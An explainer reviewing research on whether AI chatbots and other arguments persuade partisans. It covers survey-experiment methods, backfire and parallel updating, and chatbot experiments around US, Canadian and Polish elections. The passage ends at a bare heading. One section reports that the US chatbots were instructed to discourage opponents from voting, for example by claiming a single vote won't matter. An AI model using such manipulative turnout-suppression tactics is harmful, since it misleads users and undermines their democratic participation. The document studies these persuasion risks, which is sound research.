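# Can AI-generated arguments move people across partisan lines, or only reinforce them?

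## What does it mean for an argument to cross party lines?

Political persuasion is the use of argument to change what people think about a policy or candidate, or whether they take part in politics. An argument crosses party lines when it persuades someone who supports the other side. Campaigns and canvassers have always tried to do this, and in recent years researchers have tested whether AI systems can too, usually by having a chatbot hold a short written conversation with a paid participant about a policy or an election. The results are easy to misread because an average shift in opinion can come from winning over opponents, strengthening supporters' existing views, or both.

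A language model is the software behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots. It learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and developers then train it further to hold a conversation. To make it argue for a side, researchers give it written instructions before the conversation starts that specify the position to defend and often include the participant's own views.

### Four things an argument can do

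Much of the vocabulary is older than AI. Lazarsfeld distinguished activation, reinforcement and conversion in *The Reinforcement Effect* and the chapters on either side of it, which are about the 1940 US presidential campaign in Erie County, Ohio. Four terms now cover the main possibilities, and an invented voter shows how they differ.

Dana rates her candidate preference at 70 on a scale from 0 (strong support for the Democrat) to 100 (strong support for the Republican). She rates her likelihood of voting at 60 on a scale from 0 (definitely will not vote) to 100 (definitely will vote). In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) used similar scales before the 2024 US election, with Kamala Harris at 0 and Donald Trump at 100 on the first.

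Suppose Dana starts at 70 and talks with a chatbot that argues for the Democrat. If she ends at 62, that is moderation, because she still prefers the Republican. If she ends at 45, she has crossed the midpoint, which is conversion. Now suppose the chatbot argues for the Republican. If she ends at 80, that is reinforcement of a view she already had. If she stays at 70 but her likelihood of voting rises from 60 to 75, that is mobilization, and the Republican is more likely to get her vote even though her opinion of the candidates hasn't changed.

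An argument can convert people by moving them to the other side, or moderate them by weakening a view they still hold. On a 100-point scale, a voter who moves from 52 to 48 has changed sides, while one who moves from 95 to 60 has not. The average shift is therefore a poor measure of how many people changed sides, and some researchers count them separately. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with Americans who held economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as beliefs about the benefits of rent control. Among participants who had read nothing beforehand about bias in the chatbot, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. About 34% of them reversed their view, going from at least moderate agreement to none, or to agreement with the opposing statement.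 This count slightly overstates conversion because it includes people who dropped a belief without adopting its opposite.

Mobilization is also hard to measure, because people can easily say they will act without doing so. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both what people said, such as their support for a petition, and what they did, such as donating a bonus.

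### Crossing an attitude and crossing a party

Political scientists call an argument counter-attitudinal when it opposes the view a person currently holds, regardless of which party the person supports or the argument favours. A Republican who wants a higher minimum wage and hears the case against it is hearing a counter-attitudinal argument from the side of her own party (the in-party). A Republican who opposes the increase and hears the case for it is hearing one from the side of the opposing party (the out-party). The two might shift by the same amount on a survey scale, but the first would move toward her party's usual position and the second away from it.

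Most AI experiments on policy test whether arguments can persuade people who disagree with them, whatever their party. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked participants about either raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour or letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay in-state college tuition. In their second study, the chatbot argued against whatever the participant had answered. Support for either proposal is the more Democratic position, so the supporters it argued with were probably mostly Democrats. But party didn't determine which argument a participant heard, and a Republican who supported the $15 wage got the Republican argument against it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 707 political issues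 in Britain and likewise singled out participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, a group defined by attitude rather than party.

In elections, preferring a candidate is nearly the same as supporting that candidate's party, but the two can still differ. In their Canadian experiment, Lin and colleagues classed people as supporters of one leader or the other by their score on the candidate scale, so a lifelong Liberal who had soured on the Liberal leader would count as a supporter of the Conservative leader.

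An argument can cross party lines through its content or, separately, because its speaker belongs to the other party. The two are hard to separate in ordinary conversation because the parties have well-known positions on many issues, so a stranger who disagrees with a partisan usually belongs to the other party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) used a chatbot to separate them. Each of 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans chose an issue and stated a position on it. The chatbot was then randomly assigned to speak as a Democrat or a Republican and, independently, to agree or disagree with the participant. The two less familiar combinations, a fellow partisan who disagrees and an opponent who agrees, show whether people respond to the argument or to the party label. Few AI studies have been designed to make that comparison.

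### How to read a persuasion experiment

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) points out that nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments. In these experiments, researchers use a questionnaire and randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which gets the persuasive message, or a comparison group, which does not. According to EGAP's guide *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, random assignment allows researchers to draw causal conclusions. Since only chance separates the groups at the start, a difference in their answers at the end can be attributed to the message.

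The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is a good example of the procedure. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements on a political issue. The treatment group then talked with a language model for two to ten turns, and everyone rated the statements again. The treatment effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the comparison group's. If those averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 percentage points.

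"Percentage points" can mean something else, however. In the minimum wage experiments, Chen and colleagues collected answers on a five-point scale, then reduced them to two categories, support and everything else. An effect of 8 points on that measure means that eight more people in every hundred became supporters. The measure counts a shift from neutral to mild support in full but misses a shift from strong to mild opposition. The choice of unit can make the effect of the same conversation look modest or very large. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue openly against participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers spread), or about half a point on a five-point scale. When the researchers treated a single question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no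 ballot, the effect was 21 percentage points.

The meaning of a measured effect also depends on the comparison group. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, showed theirs a video on an unrelated subject. In an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure, Lin and colleagues had theirs talk with a chatbot that argued for cats over dogs. Their experiment on the 2025 Canadian election had no neutral group. Instead, 1,530 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative. Participants who got the pro-Carney chatbot were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose Carney than those who got the pro-Poilievre one. Their own likelihood of choosing him rose 5.0 points from before the conversation to after it. The 8.4-point difference reflects two chatbots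 pulling in opposite directions, so it shouldn't be read as the effect of one.

Even so, the change from before to after is generally weaker evidence, because things other than the argument can change an answer. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomized evaluations, warns that a before-and-after comparison is valid only if nothing but the programme under study affected the outcome. People may answer differently because they have just spent ten minutes thinking about the subject, or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to see.

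Change among opponents is also harder to measure because researchers identify them by their first answer. Some people give an extreme answer because of a passing mood or a careless click, and would answer closer to the middle the next time even without hearing an argument. Suppose opponents who talk with a chatbot go from 20 to 29, while opponents in the comparison group go from 20 to 24. The argument accounts for five of the nine points, but without the comparison group, researchers would credit it with all nine.

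In the Canadian data, before-to-after changes and the comparison between chatbots give different results. Carney supporters who began below 100 on the likelihood of voting rose by 5.4 points after talking with the pro-Carney chatbot, and those who began at exactly 100 fell by 1.2. Drift alone could produce that pattern, because people at the top of a scale can only go down. When Lin and colleagues compared Carney supporters across the two chatbots, the difference was 0.45 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −1.75 to 2.65. The experiment therefore provides no firm evidence that the chatbot mobilized them. The 1.2-point fall in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study is also a before-to-after figure, since everyone there talked with ChatGPT and only what they read about it first was randomized.

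Randomization is also limited because researchers can randomly assign people to talk with a chatbot but not to oppose a policy. Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that chatbots were more persuasive when arguing for the Democratic position than against it. They cautioned that this might reflect the people as much as the arguments, since those who start out opposed to a policy differ in many ways from those who start out in favour.

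A follow-up survey weeks later shows how much of an effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with one model, GPT-4o, remained. Asking people whether a message seemed persuasive can't replace these measurements. Chen, Kalla and their co-authors noted in 2025 that such ratings rarely track how much a message changes attitudes.

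### What an average can hide

Even a sound treatment effect is an average over everyone in the study. Suppose half the participants start out opposed to the chatbot's position, at an average of 30 out of 100, and half start out in favour, at an average of 70. All the shifts below are differences from a comparison group.

| Who moves | Opponents | Supporters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents alone | 30 → 36 | 70 → 70 | +3 |
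| Supporters alone | 30 → 30 | 70 → 76 | +3 |
| Both | 30 → 33 | 70 → 73 | +3 |

The average shift is 3 points in every row. In the first row, the chatbot made its opponents' views more moderate, while in the second it only reinforced the views of people who already agreed with it. The same average could even include a backlash, with agreement rising by 10 points among supporters and falling by 4 among opponents. Only separate results for opponents and supporters can distinguish these cases.

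Some study designs can answer only part of the question. When every participant hears an argument against their own view, as in the experiments of Velez and colleagues, researchers can detect moderation, conversion and backlash, but not the effect of arguments people already like. Measuring that effect requires some participants to talk with a chatbot on their own side, as in the election experiments of Lin and colleagues.

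### Two kinds of polarization

Whether persuasion unites or divides a country depends on how we define division. Issue polarization is the distance between the policy views of the two parties' supporters. If Democrats average 80 on support for a higher minimum wage and Republicans average 35, the distance is 45 points. Arguments can narrow or widen that distance, depending on whose views they change.

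Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and how warmly they feel toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), so someone who gives her own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. That gap can narrow because she warms to the other party or cools toward her own. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people rated their warmth toward the other party on such a scale before and after a ten-minute chat with a bot that played one of its typical members. Kim and colleagues observed both kinds of change. An opponent who agreed with participants mainly raised their warmth toward the other party, while a fellow partisan who disagreed mainly lowered their warmth toward their own. Participants' own positions on the issue did not detectably change in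 either case.

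## Do partisans resist arguments from the other side?

People judge arguments from the other side harshly, but on average they still move a little toward them. Many political scientists once expected these arguments to fail or even backfire. They usually explained this by motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits their existing beliefs or group loyalty. The most pessimistic form of the theory predicts backlash, in which people shift away from an argument they have just heard, but later experiments have found very little of it.

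### The case for resistance

In the best-known experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, tested how people who disagree about the death penalty respond to the same mixed evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. The students rated each study on scales from −8 to 8 and reported how far their own views had shifted.

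Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reproduce the figures from the original study by Lord and colleagues. Supporters of the death penalty rated how convincing each of two studies was, giving an average of 1.4 to the one that found deterrence and −1.8 to the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. By the end, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable. Lord and colleagues called the lopsided ratings "biased assimilation" and the growing gap in attitudes "attitude polarization".

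Later research supports the ratings result more than the polarization result. The students estimated how much their own views had changed, and Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on capital punishment when participants did this. But Guess and Coppock point out that no replication found polarization by comparing attitudes measured before and after participants saw the evidence. One of those replications, Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent. The original experiment also had no comparison group, since every student read both studies.

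Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tried to solve the measurement problem by asking participants six questions about each issue before and after they read arguments about it. They ran two laboratory studies on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. They took the arguments from real organisations such as the National Rifle Association because they suspected that earlier experiments had used material too bland to provoke anyone.

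In one task, students told to be even-handed rated the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against it. Those with strong views or a lot of political knowledge mostly rated their own side's arguments as stronger. They also spent about four to seven seconds longer on opposing arguments. In the second study, students also wrote down their thoughts, and nearly all their thoughts about opposing arguments were criticisms. In another task, students chose eight arguments to read out of sixteen, each labelled with its source. The most knowledgeable third chose 70% to 75% of their arguments from groups on their own side.

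Attitudes then moved further apart among the students with the most knowledge, the strongest views or the most biased reading habits. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action, a one-point difference in attitude beforehand grew to about 1.27 points afterwards. Careless answers would normally shrink the difference to less than one point, so survey noise probably doesn't explain the increase.

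It is less clear that the opposing arguments caused the change. Again, there was no comparison group, and in the task where students chose what to read, the most knowledgeable students mostly read arguments for their own side. Those arguments could have polarized them by persuading them, even if they didn't resist the other side's arguments.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

Nyhan and Reifler (2008) used a comparison group in *When Corrections Fail*, published in a journal in 2010. In their first experiment, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that added that an official report had documented that Iraq lacked weapons of mass destruction. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had possessed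 such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

The correction worked on very liberal students, but among conservatives it raised the estimated probability of "somewhat" agreeing with the false claim from 30% to 52%. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. A correction to the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue also backfired among conservatives, raising the estimated probability of "somewhat" agreeing from 35% to 48%. Correcting a false belief more common among liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research, did not change liberals' views in either direction.

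The evidence for these results was weak from the start. Only a quarter of the first sample, about 33 students, placed themselves right of centre. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment in 2006 with a simpler article and question, the correction worked on conservatives. It backfired only among those who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, a group of just eight students.

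Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then tested for backfire on a much larger scale, with more than 10,100 people reading corrections on 52 issues across five experiments. The issues included polarized ones, where the theory most clearly predicts backfire, but Wood and Porter found no correction that reliably caused it. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that the corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. An earlier version of the study, with 36 topics, found backfire only on Iraq's weapons, according to Poynter (2016).

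Nyhan came to agree that backfire is extremely rare. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021), he wrote that he and Reifler had observed it in only two of their five experiments, and that journalists and other researchers had stretched the finding far beyond that. He argued that false beliefs last instead because the effects of corrections fade, politicians keep repeating the claims, and the people who believe them seldom see the corrections. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

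More recent reviews reach similar conclusions. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) lists more than a dozen studies, published up to 2023, that failed to find a consistent backfire effect. But most of this research concerns factual corrections, and people can accept a fact without changing sides on a policy. Nyhan notes that people often accept a correction and then interpret it to suit their party, for instance by changing whom they blame.

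### Parallel updating

Guess and Coppock tested policy opinions as well as factual beliefs. In three experiments, they recorded participants' views and later showed them randomly assigned evidence or arguments. One experiment took place in June 2016, days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, when people were fiercely debating gun control. The researchers showed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans graphs from an invented study linking strict gun laws to either less or more gun violence. In another experiment, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage.

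The third experiment repeated the death penalty study and added the comparison groups it had lacked. Some participants read one study on each side, as in 1979, while others read two on the same side or studies with no clear result. The 118 people who read mixed evidence responded much like the Stanford students. Supporters and opponents each rated the study on their own side as better and said they had moved further from the other side. But when Guess and Coppock compared the randomly assigned groups, both sides had moved in the direction of the evidence they read.

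The table gives some of their estimates, adjusted for participants' earlier answers and backgrounds. The wage effects are relative to people who watched one video from each side.

| Message | Outcome | Opponents of the policy | Supporters of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs linking strict gun laws to more violence | Support for stricter laws | −3 percentage points | −7 percentage points |
| Two videos for a higher minimum wage | Preferred hourly wage | +$0.60 | +$1.40 |
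| Two videos against a higher minimum wage | Preferred hourly wage | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |
| Two studies finding that executions deter crime, rather than two finding the opposite | Belief in deterrence, from 1 to 7 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

This is parallel updating, in which people on both sides move in the same direction, by similar amounts, when given the same evidence. The death penalty row fits this description almost exactly. The wage rows fit only in direction, because supporters of a higher minimum wage moved more than twice as far as opponents, whether the videos argued for or against an increase. A simple theory of reinforcement would predict larger shifts only from videos that people already agreed with.

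Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the message, and 11 were statistically significant. The 3-point shift among gun control opponents was not significant, and participants' views on specific gun policies barely changed. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can't rule out backlash in particular individuals. They suspect backlash may be more likely where the two sides routinely insult each other, whereas their graphs and videos contained no insults.

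*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) extended the argument to dozens of policy issues. In its opening example, Americans read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, under which nearly everyone would pay the same percentage of income. Among 860 people recruited online, the article raised support for the tax on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Ten days later, 80% of the effect remained for Republicans and 58% for Democrats.

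Coppock presents this as clear evidence of parallel persuasion because both parties moved toward Paul's position. But Republicans already favoured the flat tax more and moved about twice as far, so the gap between the parties grew by about 0.6 points. An argument can therefore moderate opponents' views and still increase polarization on the issue. Ruling out backlash doesn't rule out greater polarization, and Coppock's evidence is much stronger against backlash. He grants that effect sizes can differ between groups.

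### Why people can dislike an argument and still move

Coppock attributes the earlier confusion to researchers assuming that people who criticized an argument were not persuaded by it. In the repeated death penalty experiment, opponents of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence −1.54 for how convincing it was. Yet opponents who read two such studies ended up believing in deterrence more than those who read two studies against it. People can think a study is poor and still give it a little weight.

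It is tempting to go further and conclude that people who move by equal amounts must be reasoning without bias. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows why that doesn't follow. In its simplest form:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence for a claim is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the claim is that a higher minimum wage would eliminate few jobs. An opponent of the increase puts the chance that this is true at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a supporter puts it at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Both read a study whose result they consider three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

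The opponent's odds become 3 to 4, a 43% chance, and the supporter's become 12 to 1, or 92%. The opponent has moved 23 percentage points and the supporter 12, although they gave the study the same weight. Unequal movement therefore does not prove bias.

Now suppose the opponent had also moved by only 12 points, to 32%. The two would have updated in parallel, but the opponent would have treated the result as about 1.9 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, while the supporter treated it as three times as likely. So both sides can move equally even when one discounts unwelcome evidence in the way motivated reasoning predicts.

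Such discounting may be reasonable. Taber and Lodge concede that a carefully formed opinion may deserve more trust than new information from a political opponent with a motive to mislead. Even backlash can be consistent with Bayes' rule. If a reader believes that a think tank publishes good news about a policy mainly when the policy is failing, a favourable report should lower her opinion of the policy. Experiments like these measure how far an argument moves people, which doesn't show whether they reasoned well.

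### When the party leader disagrees

Coppock set aside group cues, or party cues, which are messages that only tell people where their party stands. These can push the two parties' supporters in opposite directions. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* describes an experiment by Hill and Huber (2019) in which people who learned how each party had voted in Congress shifted their own positions toward their party's. Real arguments usually compete with such cues, so it matters whether a cue makes an argument less persuasive or only has a separate effect.

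In *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. The leaders' positions influenced partisans' attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that knowing them made the arguments meaningfully less effective. According to Rand in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, partisans treated the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence. Brailey and Kelly reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (2024) and reached the same results.

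People can easily mistake the effect of a party cue for resistance to an argument. Suppose a Republican rates her support for a policy at 40 out of 100. Learning that Trump opposes it lowers her rating by 8 points, and an argument for it raises her rating by 4, so she ends at 36. She is further from the argument's position than when she started, but the argument still had its full effect, because without it she would have ended at 32. Researchers could detect this only by comparing people who got both the cue and the argument with people who got the cue alone.

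In one respect, the experiment put less partisan pressure on people than ordinary politics does, since it gave the leaders' positions without the justifications that partisan media usually supply. It also tested messages that a person's own leader disagreed with, rather than messages from someone in the other party, who may be less persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, interpret Coppock's work and similar studies as showing that information persuades only when there are no strong cues about the sender's group, so they kept explicit group cues out of their own AI messages.

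Newer work suggests that the content of an argument can reduce a party's influence. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which people who received clear information about a policy relied less on party cues. Encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference. This casts some doubt on the idea that partisans follow their party mainly because they don't make the effort to think, and suggests that many of them lack information they would use.

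### Why campaigns still change so few votes

Campaigns apparently don't win over many of their opponents' voters, which is surprising if most people move toward the arguments they hear. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own. In these experiments, researchers randomly chose which voters a campaign contacted, for example by post, by phone or at the door, and later compared their choices with those of other voters. The best estimate of the average effect of contact on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero.

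This finding conflicts less with parallel updating than it first appears to, partly because the two sets of studies measure different things. Coppock studied opinions on policies, many of which people rarely think about. In a general election, voters see party labels on the ballot and have usually heard a great deal about the candidates, so one more leaflet adds little. Kalla and Broockman did find persuasive effects in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where party labels can't guide the choice.

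Survey experiments also pay participants to read the message, while a voter can throw a leaflet away or close the door. Taber and Lodge's students favoured sources that shared their views when they could choose, and Guess and Coppock caution that their own results may not hold where people can avoid opposing information. They also cite research suggesting that many people avoid political news from either side by choosing entertainment instead. Most of the chatbot experiments also leave out this kind of avoidance.

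Persuasive effects also fade with time. Coppock estimates that a message such as an opinion article or video advertisement typically has an immediate effect of about five percentage points, and finds that a third to a half of an effect remains after ten days. Kalla and Broockman found that early contact could persuade voters when researchers measured the effect immediately, but that the effect had faded by election day.

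These differences multiply. Suppose a leaflet shifts the people who read it by 5 percentage points, only one recipient in five reads it, and 40% of the effect lasts until the election. The average effect on all recipients is then 0.4 points. With an evenly divided electorate and no earlier survey to compare against, researchers would need roughly 250,000 voters in each group to reliably detect an effect that small. A leaflet could therefore slightly move nearly everyone who read it and still produce an estimate near zero.

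Campaigns can sometimes be more persuasive by choosing their audience. Kalla and Broockman found signs of persuasion when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing campaign invested heavily in identifying the voters most likely to be moved by hearing about those positions. Such cases were rare, and few campaigns put that much effort into finding those voters.

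## Do AI advocates for a candidate win over opponents or rally supporters?

Ordinary campaign contact changes almost no votes in general elections, which makes them a hard test for an AI advocate. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election, Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre before the 2025 Canadian election, and Rafał Trzaskowski or his right-leaning rival Karol Nawrocki before the 2025 Polish presidential election. In the US, the chatbots changed opponents' preferences more than supporters', but increased the likelihood of voting only among supporters. The evidence that chatbots can win over opponents is considerably stronger than the evidence that they mobilize supporters.

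The US experiment had 2,306 participants and took place in late August and early September 2024. A random half named the policy issue that mattered most to their vote, and the rest named the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most. They wrote a few sentences about it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to back Harris or Trump. Before and after the conversation, they rated their candidate preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) and their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100. They also chose whom they would vote for if the election were that day. The Canadian experiment and the Polish experiment (2,118 participants in Poland) were similar, but everyone discussed a policy issue.

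### Preferences moved more among opponents

Participants who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot ended 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. The gap was about 3.8 points for conversations about policy and about 2 points for conversations about personal qualities. The difference between the two topics was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded 65 people who had failed an attention check.

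The gap between the chatbots was also smaller among Harris supporters than among Trump supporters. Based on the researchers' regression, the estimated gap was about 2.1 points for a participant one standard deviation below the average starting score, which is close to the Harris end of the scale. It was about 3.7 points for a participant one standard deviation above the average, who clearly favoured Trump.

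The 2.1-point gap among firm Harris supporters may have arisen because the pro-Trump chatbot drew them toward Trump, the pro-Harris chatbot reinforced their support for Harris, or both. They were already near 0, which left little room for reinforcement, so most of the gap probably came from the pro-Trump chatbot.

Changes from before to after the conversation also suggest that opponents moved most. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe the chatbots as better at persuading people who initially opposed their candidate than at mobilizing supporters. They put the overall shift at around 2 to 3 points, more than the average effect of political advertising.

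Supporters had less room to move, however. In the peer review file for the study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the researchers acknowledged to referees that most supporters began at or very near their own candidate's end of the scale. The smaller shift among supporters therefore doesn't show that a chatbot's arguments appeal less to people who already agree with it.

The effects were much larger outside the US. With the standard instructions, the gap in preference between participants who talked to the two chatbots was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Each chatbot moved its own participants by about 5 points during the conversation, and in both countries opponents again moved more than supporters. The researchers suggest that Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, so a chatbot had less to add. They also mention two other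 possible explanations: Canada and Poland have more than two significant parties, and the US chatbots may have given opponents a confusing message.

Feelings toward the parties followed a similar pattern. In the US, which chatbot people talked with had no detectable effect on how warmly they felt toward Democrats or Republicans. In Canada, participants felt 3.9 points warmer toward the Conservatives after talking with the pro-Poilievre chatbot than with the pro-Carney one, and the gap was larger among people who initially felt colder toward the party. The corresponding gap for the Liberals was 2.2 points. In Poland, each chatbot raised warmth toward its candidate's voters by about 5 points compared with the other chatbot.

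### Only some supporters became more likely to vote

In the US, Trump supporters' average likelihood of voting rose by 2.64 points after they talked with the pro-Trump chatbot, and Harris supporters' rose by 2.37 points after they talked with the pro-Harris one. Among people who talked with the other side's chatbot, the average increases were 0.4 points in one group and 0.2 in the other, neither statistically significant.

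The table shows the differences between the two chatbots in all three countries. For likelihood of voting, a positive number means supporters were more likely to vote after talking with their own side's chatbot than with the other side's. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard instructions.

| Election | Gap in candidate preference, everyone | Gap in likelihood of voting, supporters of Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski | Gap in likelihood of voting, supporters of Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki |
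|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | +2.1 | +2.2 |
| Canada | 10.0 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.6 (not significant) |
| Poland | 9.9 | +4.4 | −2.0 (not significant) |

At least half of each US candidate's supporters began at 100, the top of the scale, so ceiling effects are severe on this measure. Among those who began lower, the gap between the chatbots was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. Among those who began at 100, it was 0.8 and 0.5. Their scores could not rise, so these gaps mean that scores fell less after people talked with their own side's chatbot.

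These US results are more convincing than the Canadian figures for people who began below the top of the scale. In that Canadian group, Poilievre supporters' scores rose by 5.6 points after they talked with the pro-Poilievre chatbot, much like those of the Carney supporters described earlier. But drift toward the middle of the scale can produce such before-and-after changes. The US figures compare people with similar starting scores who talked with different chatbots. Drift should affect both groups equally, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

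The Canadian results are consistent with the US result. The 95% confidence interval for Poilievre supporters runs from −0.9 to 4.0 points and, like the one for Carney supporters given earlier, includes an effect as large as the American one. The Canadian experiment was too small to distinguish a modest effect from none.

The Polish results are harder to interpret. Besides the standard chatbot, the researchers tested versions told to avoid facts, to avoid tailoring their arguments to the participant, or simply to persuade, with no advice about how. All these versions encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote. Adding up the regression coefficients gives the gap in likelihood of voting for each version.

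| Polish chatbot | Trzaskowski supporters | Nawrocki supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +4.4 | −2.0 |
| No facts | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| No tailoring | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| No advice on how to persuade | −1.6 | +3.8 |

The standard version seemed to mobilize only Trzaskowski's supporters, while the version without advice seemed to mobilize only Nawrocki's. There is no obvious reason why removing the advice would reverse which side responds, so chance probably accounts for much of the pattern. The simple average gap across the four versions is 0.7 points for Trzaskowski supporters and 1.0 for Nawrocki supporters. Only the US experiment found mobilization on both sides, and its chatbots also had unusual instructions.

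### The US chatbots also discouraged opponents from voting

The researchers told each US chatbot to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the candidate's opponents less likely to. To discourage opponents, it could argue that one vote wouldn't change the outcome, that abstaining is a form of protest, or that undecided people act more responsibly by staying home. In one conversation about the Supreme Court, the chatbot praised Trump's judicial appointments and promised to explain why the participant's vote might not matter much.

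The 2-point gaps in the US turnout figures compare supporters whom one chatbot urged to vote with supporters whom another urged to stay home. In Canada and Poland, the researchers told the chatbots not to affect opponents' likelihood of voting, so the contrast was weaker.

Opponents' likelihood of voting barely changed in the US. The chatbots' attempts to discourage them from voting may have failed, or may have cancelled out an increase in interest caused by talking about the election. The experiment can't show which happened because every chatbot that discussed the candidates also tried to change turnout.

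Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who refereed *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* and later wrote a commentary on it, raised a related problem. A chatbot that urges a Harris supporter to prefer Trump and also tells her not to vote is giving her a mixed message. The study's researchers agreed that this might have reduced the US effects, and in the later experiments they stopped telling the chatbot to discourage voting. They also warned in the article that the different instructions make it hard to separate persuasion from the reinforcement of supporters' intention to vote.

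### None of the election experiments had a neutral comparison group

The US and Polish experiments, like the Canadian one, compared the two candidates' chatbots only with each other, so they can't show how much of the effect came from winning over opponents and how much from reinforcing supporters.

Suppose a chatbot moves opponents 3 points toward its candidate and supporters 1 point. The same result would appear if it moved both groups 2 points while everyone's answers also drifted 1 point toward the middle of the scale, since the drift would add to the persuasion among opponents and subtract from it among supporters. If the rival chatbot is equally persuasive, the gap between the two chatbots is 4 points in both cases, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. That requires a control group that talked about something else.

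In Poland, Nawrocki supporters moved 3.3 points toward Trzaskowski after talking with a pro-Nawrocki chatbot that avoided facts. Lin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot caused the shift, which would mean that supporters reacted against arguments for their own candidate. But supporters started near Nawrocki's end of the scale, with little room to move further toward him, so drift could also explain some or all of the shift.

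Drift probably doesn't explain the whole difference between opponents and supporters. Firm supporters had very little room to move further toward their own candidate, so much of the gap between the chatbots must have come from the other side's arguments, unless their own side's chatbot mainly kept them from drifting away. But the exact ratio of opponents' shifts to supporters' shifts is very uncertain.

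### Why vote choice rose in both groups

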